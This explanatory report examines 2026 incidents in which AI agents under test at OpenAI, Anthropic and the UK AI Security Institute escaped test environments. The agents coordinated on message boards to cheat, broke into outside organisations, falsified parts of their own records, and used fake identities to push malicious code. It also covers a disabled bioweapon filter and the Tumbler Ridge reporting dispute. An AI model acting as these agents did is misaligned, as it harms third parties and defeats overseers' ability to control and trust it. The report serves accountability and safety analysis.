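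OpenAI updated its post on 28 and 29 July. It said the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It also said that it was working with the security company CrowdStrike, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would assess the models' behaviour. In these updates, OpenAI still did not mention the warnings of May and June or the security incident of 5 July.

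In August, OpenAI disclosed more at the Black Hat security conference. METR writes that OpenAI described message boards dating back to May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. The technical report of 26 August added what employees had known: the internal team's observation, the advice given on 27 June, and the gap in what the leaders knew in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summed this up by saying that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

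Publishing in stages was better than waiting five weeks to publish a full report. On 21 July OpenAI had known of its involvement for only a day, and other companies could use even an incomplete account to protect themselves.

The defence is weaker for the updates in late July. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July, and set the review period to start on 26 June because agents had first gained administrator control of the shared server that day. OpenAI therefore knew by 29 July that the trouble had begun at least two weeks before the break-in, but it left this out of that day's update. The omission does not prove that OpenAI was hiding the facts, since it may have wanted to check them first. But OpenAI published the dates of the warnings last, although outsiders need them most to judge the people involved.

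Even the August report does not explain why staff acted as they did, and Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it contained essentially none of their reasoning. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may publish more. On 16 September, the company disclosed six further incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

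### The outside review

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the July message board.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Many had received unanswerable test questions, and they worked together on ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did.

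METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record, which is the worst finding for anyone who has to reconstruct such an incident. At least 96 of the agents' records, about 7%, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An employee who has to account for a decision may therefore need logs that the models cannot access.

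OpenAI first gave METR a selection of about 80 records, then about 200 more. When METR tried to match messages to the agents that sent them, it found that most of the senders were missing. OpenAI checked, estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the reviewers back to examine a much fuller set. METR estimates that the final set covered over 90% of activity on the message board. If the reviewers had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have missed most of the attack.

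METR discloses other weaknesses in the review. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work, although METR writes that the report notes any removals important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

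The review provides much less evidence about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed to examine seven questions, all about the models and the test: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation, its planned repairs, and how the behaviour had developed in training.

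The late-May observation was also outside the dates under review. The 27 June advice was within them, but none of the seven questions concerned what employees knew or decided, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the human decisions.

### Would the new protocol have changed the decision of 27 June?

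OpenAI plans to add a four-part escalation protocol to its existing incident plan. It published an outline of the protocol in August, when it was still developing much of the detail.

One part is a list of triggers, in which OpenAI will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or separate runs. The discoveries of 27 June fit both, so under this rule the on-call staff could not have closed the matter themselves. The team in late May would also have had to escalate its observation.

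However, OpenAI has not published the severity levels, and staff may be tempted to choose a low one during a hacking test because the model is supposed to attack software. The levels will help only if they distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

The protocol also sets out a route for warnings from employees and automated monitors. This would have been most useful in May, because if the internal team's observation had reached the on-call staff, they would have recognised the events of 27 June as a recurrence. In September OpenAI began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which suggests that it also saw a gap here.

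OpenAI estimates that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That could well have been enough time to prevent the break-in. But the estimate concerns the July tests, so it does not show that the monitors would have changed the decision in June, and METR's review did not cover the estimate.

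Another part specifies which teams must join a response. A security engineer who looks at strange traffic will usually ask whether an intruder is responsible, while a researcher who studies how models misbehave might ask why agents from separate runs are exchanging messages. If someone had asked the second question on 27 June, the advice could have been different. If someone had asked it on 5 July, leaders could have learned that they had more than a broken server to deal with. This is partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not said which specialists took part on either date, but the company concedes that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

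The last part settles who has the authority to make decisions in these incidents. This would probably have mattered least on 27 June, because the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test and clearer authority would not have changed that. It would have mattered more on 7 July, because the person approving the restart would have had to take responsibility for it and might have asked what the agents had been doing on the server. Investigators would also know whom to question.

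The 30-minute rule for severe alerts requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. The alert on 27 June was correct, so a strict reading of the rule would have required the responders to stop the test. But they knew what had caused the alert, and people often dismiss an alarm once they can explain it. "It's only the hacking test" is an easy explanation to accept. OpenAI could remove doubt about how the rule applies by stating that knowing the cause of an alert is not enough to keep a test running.

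OpenAI has also described the rule in connection with monitors that read models' reasoning, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a network security tool. If the rule had covered that tool on 19 July, and staff had quickly identified the right test, they could have stopped the test by about 12:35. The agents gained access to the stored secrets at 14:43.

The protocol would probably have brought the June decision to more people and given them more information. It is less certain that they would have stopped the test, and stopping it might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused some of its tests after 5 July, but agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. A pause in June would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out why its agents kept contacting each other and leaving their environment.

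### How clear were the signals?

OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission that the company fell short. The difference may matter to the state attorneys general who were already investigating.

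There is a serious case for leniency towards the on-call staff. They were watching a test in which models are supposed to attack software, so hostile-looking traffic was normal. They had no evidence of harm to anyone outside the company. OpenAI describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack, so the staff had no precedent to learn from. The important alert is easier to identify in hindsight, and several of the most alarming facts, such as the use of Hugging Face accounts in May, emerged only when investigators reviewed old records.

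The staff needed only to recognise that the seal around the test had failed, not to foresee an attack on Hugging Face. They had direct evidence of the failure, because agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages and moving around the network. OpenAI had also switched off the models' usual safeguards for this test and was not monitoring their reasoning, so the sealed environment was the main protection for everyone else. This made a leak much more serious than in an ordinary test, where it might have been tolerable.

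This argument does not apply equally to each date. Too little is known about late May to judge the team, which may have reported exactly what it saw. The advice given on 27 June looks like a mistake, but an understandable one, because the people who gave it had no clear rules and did not know about the earlier observation.

The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. OpenAI resumed hacking tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning, two days after its responders established that agents under test had taken administrator control of an internal server. The leaders of the July response can fairly say that nobody had told them about the message board, but the server takeover was reason enough to wait. If the leaders lacked information that their own on-call staff had recorded or could have supplied, whoever was responsible for OpenAI's incident process should answer for that.

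OpenAI could resolve much of the remaining doubt by publishing the notes from 27 June and the number of similar alerts that staff handled that month. If there were dozens and all the others proved harmless, the advice to continue was the kind of error any on-call team sometimes makes. If this was the only alert in which agents got out of their test environment, the advice is much harder to excuse.

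## Anthropic's disclosures of its own failures, 2026

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its hacking tests and found that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations too. It published the finding nine days later. In August it disclosed that a safeguard against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had attacked a real software project during a government test.

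Anthropic has not reported any early warnings like those OpenAI's staff received and misjudged, so the main question in its case is why nobody noticed anything worth raising.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic began reading the records on 23 July, found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it told the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

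Stopping first was sensible because it would have caused only some delay if the suspicion had been wrong, and Anthropic did it before it knew whether the models had harmed anyone. The decision to wait over the weekend before contacting the organisations is harder to judge. Claude had taken credentials from at least two of them, and they could not replace those credentials without knowing they had been taken. But the oldest of the three incidents dated from April, so a few more days probably added little to the exposure, and Anthropic may have needed the time to work out whom to contact. It still had not reached one of the three organisations when it published.

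The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them contained an attack. In four, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

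Anthropic's first search found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it had missed some. In August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic noticed a further set of tests with internet access. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the earliest known incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic announced it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and explained that it had used AI agents for the first search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly.

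Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The result is reassuring, although Anthropic again relied on its own model to find misconduct by its models.

### Who should have checked the connection

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that neither had known of the error. It did not explain which of them had agreed to check the connection. Perhaps each thought the other had done so, which is a common reason checks are missed when two companies share a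 job.

Anthropic said both companies could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the runs live and read the logs more carefully. Irregular had also chosen the fictional company name that turned out to belong to a real website. Anthropic nevertheless said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless" style of review.

That attitude is good for fixing things, but it does not settle which company should compensate the affected organisations, and it leaves Irregular's part vague. Irregular said publicly that such risks would "require closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", as Chan reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Irregular was also conducting its own investigation.

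Irregular is responsible for the environment it built, but Anthropic probably bears more of the responsibility. Anthropic commissioned the tests, ran the models without their usual safeguards, and had the records that later revealed the attacks. It could have found the problem at any time by reading those records.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For most tests, it had run automated reviews only afterwards, and only on a sample of the records. Since April it had been running a company-wide security drive, for which it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. The drive concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, and the company named tests run by outsiders as the biggest thing it had missed.

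The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and an organisation with poor passwords may well have poor monitoring too. The only outside defences known to have reacted were the software registry's security systems, which removed the malicious package after about an hour, apparently without anyone learning where it came from.

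Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and set conditions for restarting them. Testers must keep the environment off the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look for targets elsewhere. During a run, a monitor must alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. Under these rules, the tester will do most of the work of checking the connection.

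### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed that the company's human-feedback platforms had run without its biological-weapons classifiers until April 2026. These programs, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025, scan conversations and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. Between those dates, about 50,000 people used the platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly unskilled attackers.

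The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious conversations and engineers had no alarm to assess. Whoever applied the setting to the vendors' traffic could have prevented this, as could whoever was supposed to confirm that the safeguard was working everywhere, if anyone had that job. Anthropic conceded that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, in February.

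After the discovery, Anthropic had a Claude model check every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and nearly all the others came from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 in full and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the lapse had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that similar faults existed elsewhere, and it raised its February rating for this type of risk from "very low" to "low".

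Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, identifies who discovered the lapse or whom they told. Under Anthropic's rules on non-compliance, the board should have heard promptly if investigators judged the lapse to be both a breach of policy and a material safety risk. The public learned of it about four months after the fix. Announcing the lapse while the safeguard was off would have helped attackers, but that reason for delay ended with the fix in April. Checking 133 million exchanges must have taken a while, and Anthropic then seems to have waited for its next scheduled report.

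METR's outside review of the February report had not helped, because it covered only the section on AI that speeds up AI research, and METR had no reason to ask about contractors' chat software. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no issues with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence.

The August report also described two smaller failures that Anthropic learned of by luck. In April, an outsider told the company that contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. The contractors had access to one of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

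In the other case, an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The employee who started it was not covered by logging or monitoring, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but as ai.rud.is points out, it has no record to confirm this. An employee who later has to account for such an event is in a poor position, even if they did nothing wrong.

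### When a government body runs the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models before and after release. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began checking within minutes, found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agent had also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

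The institute published its *Incident Report* a week later, on 4 August. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The institute had run the exercise 122 times on seven models, and in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

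In this case, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It had also arranged for the developers' hacking filters to be switched off, as was normal for its tests. It accepted that its design had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Some of the task instructions were wrong and led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs live. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models, but had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

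This last admission is the most useful for a safety lead, because it identifies a decision that was reasonable at first and stopped being so without anyone noticing. The timing makes it more awkward, since the harmful runs took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's announcement and after Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests. In its posts of 30 July and 31 August, Anthropic does not mention warning the institute in those days. A warning about accidental internet access might not have changed a test in which the access was deliberate, but it would have given the institute a good reason to review the test.

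Anthropic first responded that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). When Anthropic published its Risk Report ten days later, it had not yet reviewed the institute's records, so it had to rate the danger of its own model partly on someone else's account.

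On 23 October, Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses that agree on the facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute's count is ten because it includes one run by OpenAI's model. Each organisation accepted blame for its own part. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026), and AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

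XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether newer models did better in the same situation because training had improved them or because they had recognised that they were being tested. The answer matters a great deal for accountability. If training improved the models, Anthropic has repaired much of its part of the problem, but if they recognised the test, it may not have repaired anything.

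Mythos 5 had often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but in the institute's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that its justifications for this were invalid. They also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The developer therefore cannot excuse the attack as an honest mistake by the model. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

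The blogger Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". The institute does seem accountable for the conduct of the test, since it chose the settings, wrote the instructions and could have stopped the runs. Anthropic is accountable for how its model behaves and for the terms on which it provides the model without safeguards. Neither could have prevented everything alone, but that does not mean one is less to blame when the other accepts some of the blame.

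In practice, the institute is the harder of the two to hold to account. As part of a government department, it answers to ministers and Parliament, but reporting laws written for AI developers don't apply to it, and it investigated its own failure. It said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. Making the developer police such tests also has a drawback. A government tester that needs a company's approval for its set-up is less able to surprise that company, and surprise is part of the reason for government tests.

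### The argument over voluntary disclosure

The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search for incidents of its own and find four that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress who wrote to Anthropic twice about the incidents, saw nothing in its answers to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic described its search as "proactive", but it was proactive only compared with the victims, since it followed OpenAI's disclosure.

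Anthropic's first account of the incidents, published in July, was quick and unusually specific about dates, but too favourable to the company. It called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, on the grounds that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this in September, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. The company had also praised the research model for stopping when it realised its target was real, but reruns suggested that this may have been luck. The July post did not mention that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. By September there were four incidents, the first of them in January.

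All of these corrections made matters look worse. Anthropic published them itself and had warned in July that details might change, so they do not show bad faith. But readers should probably treat any company's first disclosure as a minimum account of what went wrong. A safety lead who drafts one would be wise to state what staff have found and leave out theories about why the model did it, especially theories that favour the company.

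Anthropic deliberately left the organisations unnamed, and in July it withheld most of the transcripts to protect them. It kept weaknesses in its internal monitoring out of the public Risk Report because publishing them could help a model or an attacker evade the monitoring. These are reasonable grounds. An incident that Anthropic removed from the report entirely is harder to assess. The public learned of the incident's importance only because Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents, and published the result. The review rated the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an account without the sensitive details.

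This review was a weak check on the company because the reviewer was Anthropic's own product and spent 24 minutes on a 186-page report. But it did tell outsiders more than they usually learn about such decisions. According to The Next Web, it disclosed that senior people had argued for and against raising the overall rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's disclosures contain little about people, and the posts of 30 July and 31 August do not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board. Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered his questions about whether anyone had noticed strange activity before 23 July, who was responsible for reading the network logs, and what rules govern when staff must tell leaders, victims or the government. He also objected to Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have stopped the attacks, calling it "an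 assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs.

A week after his second letter, Anthropic announced that it was releasing the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, which it had promised in July to publish within a week. Anyone can now examine how that model behaved, but the public depends on METR for the rest. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information, so METR can ask about human decisions that were outside the scope of its work at OpenAI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have ordered an outside review of the August Risk Report, but did not. Mowshowitz, who otherwise welcomed the report, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would ask for one next time.

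It is difficult to say whether candour helped Anthropic, since nobody can observe how the public would have treated a company that kept quiet and was found out. Mowshowitz came away with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic because it had revealed alarming things that it did not have to. Casar criticised Anthropic over what it had disclosed, which he called "troubling on its own terms". Chan opened with the hacked organisations, and most coverage of the August report led with the worse rating for misaligned models. None of this is unfair, but an executive at a competitor could easily conclude that it is safer not to search old records. The Next Web noted in August that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

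In a June 2026 policy proposal, before any of these failures became public, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers of the most advanced models to disclose incidents and answer to the state for them. Such a rule would benefit Anthropic, because a company that already publishes its failures looks better once its competitors have to publish theirs. If the rule required companies to search for incidents as well as report them, it would also remove the advantage they now gain by not looking.

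## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted another 27 wounded. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Its staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided not to.

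Unlike the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, where the danger came from models, this case involved a dangerous user. OpenAI's monitoring also worked, since software flagged the user's account and people read the conversations. The dispute is over who decided against warning the police and whether OpenAI had a duty to warn them.

### What staff saw and who decided

OpenAI explained its actions in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, based on what the company could see at the time, it found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral.

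O'Leary did not mention any disagreement. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the Wall Street Journal had already reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police and management decided against it. The ChatGPT user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days.

The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended reporting them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. An amended complaint filed on 8 December alleges that the company rejected this advice twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has yet tested these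 claims.

The lawsuits also differ on who rejected the advice. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane. They allege that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but cannot yet prove it. *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that British Columbia, in its own lawsuit, blames Altman and other leaders, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal.

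Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part, and that public relations played no role. In December, OpenAI told the court that Altman was not involved either. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, which suggests that the decision fell within his part of the company, but OpenAI has not named the person who made it.

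The decision rights in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework do not apply to this case, because the framework covers harm on a much larger scale than a possible school attack by one user.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the shooting, as a police spokesman confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Once the attacker's name was public, the company found a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and passed it to the police.

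### Ministers ask for an explanation

The public learned of the ban from the Journal about ten days after the attack. OpenAI then confirmed that it had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered a referral, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa to explain its protocols and its threshold for escalating threats (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Four ministers attended the meeting on 24 February. The next day, Solomon said that "of course a failure" had occurred (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). Ministers complained that OpenAI had brought no "concrete changes", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation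 (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*).

O'Leary's letter followed a day later. The main change was that OpenAI had made its threshold criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive its automated alarms are.

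O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. This is an admission that the old rule gave the wrong result, but not that anyone misapplied it. If OpenAI is right that the rule was at fault, the people who wrote it should answer for that. The plaintiffs say that investigators found a credible threat and a manager overruled them for reasons other than the rule, which would make the manager responsible.

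According to the letter, OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the shooting. If so, it could have rechecked accounts that had recently fallen just short of the old threshold, and would presumably have found this one. A safety lead who changes a threshold should make that check, because the cases most likely to matter are those the company has already read and put aside.

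Solomon made a similar request on 5 March, when he told Altman that he wanted OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the RCMP, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. AInauten's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) quotes Solomon as saying that Altman agreed to several actions. Altman later apologised to the town.

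Others wanted rules that did not depend on OpenAI's agreement. The Government of British Columbia (2026) asked Ottawa for national standards with clear reporting thresholds. Owen and Hayes (2026) argued in a memo to ministers, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, that a planned law on online harm should cover chatbots.

### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April for negligence, wrongful death and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, according to Knight (2026) in *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and damages towards costs such as a replacement school.

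OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). In December it added that it does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

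The comparison comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1970s California case in which a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman and later did so. The state's highest court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The duty is an exception, since American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime.

OpenAI has good grounds for resisting the comparison to a therapist. A therapist knows the patient and has professional training, but OpenAI sees text from hundreds of millions of people it has never met. The therapist's duty also depends on an identifiable victim, and OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of the attacker's messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. It also says that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 prompts and urged the user more than 500 times to seek professional help.

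However, a duty limited to named victims would rarely cover a school shooting, since an attacker may not have particular victims in mind. OpenAI also did more than passively carry messages. It employed investigators to look for threats like this one and had a rule for when to call the police.

The hardest question in the case is whether such a rule should create a legal duty. If it does, a company that reads dangerous conversations takes on a liability it could avoid by never looking, so some executives would prefer not to look. If it doesn't, a company can advertise its safety team and ignore the team's advice with little legal risk. A legislature could remove the first problem by requiring every large provider to review conversations. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee (2026), a Canadian lawyer, considers the province's legal theory new and the obstacles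 real.

Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chats. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley sided with the plaintiffs in a dispute over this evidence. She refused to keep the chats secret as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as guidance on making weapons, Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*. The chats can show outsiders what the reviewers were able to read in June 2025, but the court will need OpenAI's internal records or its employees' testimony to learn who overruled whom.

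The court has not ruled on liability, and EconoTimes reports that it will hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. Florida sued OpenAI separately in June over ChatGPT's safety, and its attorney general is criminally investigating the company over a different shooting, as Bond reports.

### Where to set the threshold

One argument for a lower threshold is that a teacher or parent may notice that a teenager is angry, but only the company can read what the teenager types to its chatbot. If the company does not report this, the police cannot combine it with what they already know. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had visited the attacker's home over mental health and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they handled the family, but they might also have taken no further action.

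Banning a user without reporting them protects the company's service but no one else, and it can leave the company knowing less about the user than before. This user opened another account, which OpenAI did not connect to the first until after the shooting. When a company bans someone over an alarming conversation, it should at least have to explain why it decided not to tell the police.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case exposed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. In Marple's view, the people who examine the safety systems also profit from them.

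The case against a lower threshold for reporting users to the police is that most reports would concern harmless people. Novelists, frightened teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts all write about violence. A police visit can harm someone in a mental health crisis, and a false report may affect a person for years. People who expect ChatGPT to report them may also stop confiding in it, including some whom it would have persuaded to get help. OpenAI operates in many countries, and reporting users puts them at greater risk where the police are more dangerous.

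In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, law professor Geist (2026) argued that companies should be more open about their safety practices instead of reporting more users. The two proposals could work together, because the public can't judge a reporting threshold without knowing how many accounts a company flags and refers.

A example with invented numbers shows why false alarms are so hard to avoid. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. An automated alarm catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users. Although this alarm is accurate, it still flags about 10,000 people by mistake, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are planning an attack.

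Reviewers then read all the flagged accounts. Suppose that with a strict threshold they report 40% of the dangerous users they see and 0.5% of the harmless ones, and that with a lower threshold they report 80% and 5%.

| Illustrative result | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users reported | 36 | 72 |
| Harmless users reported | 50 | 500 |
| Share of reports that are false | 58% | 87% |
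| Dangerous users missed, out of 100 | 64 | 28 |

Most reports in both columns concern harmless users. The lower threshold adds 36 dangerous users and 450 harmless ones, or about 12 harmless people for each dangerous one. Whether this is worth it depends largely on what the police do next. Many people would accept the trade if the police check their files and perhaps speak quietly with the family, but far fewer would if they send armed officers to the door.

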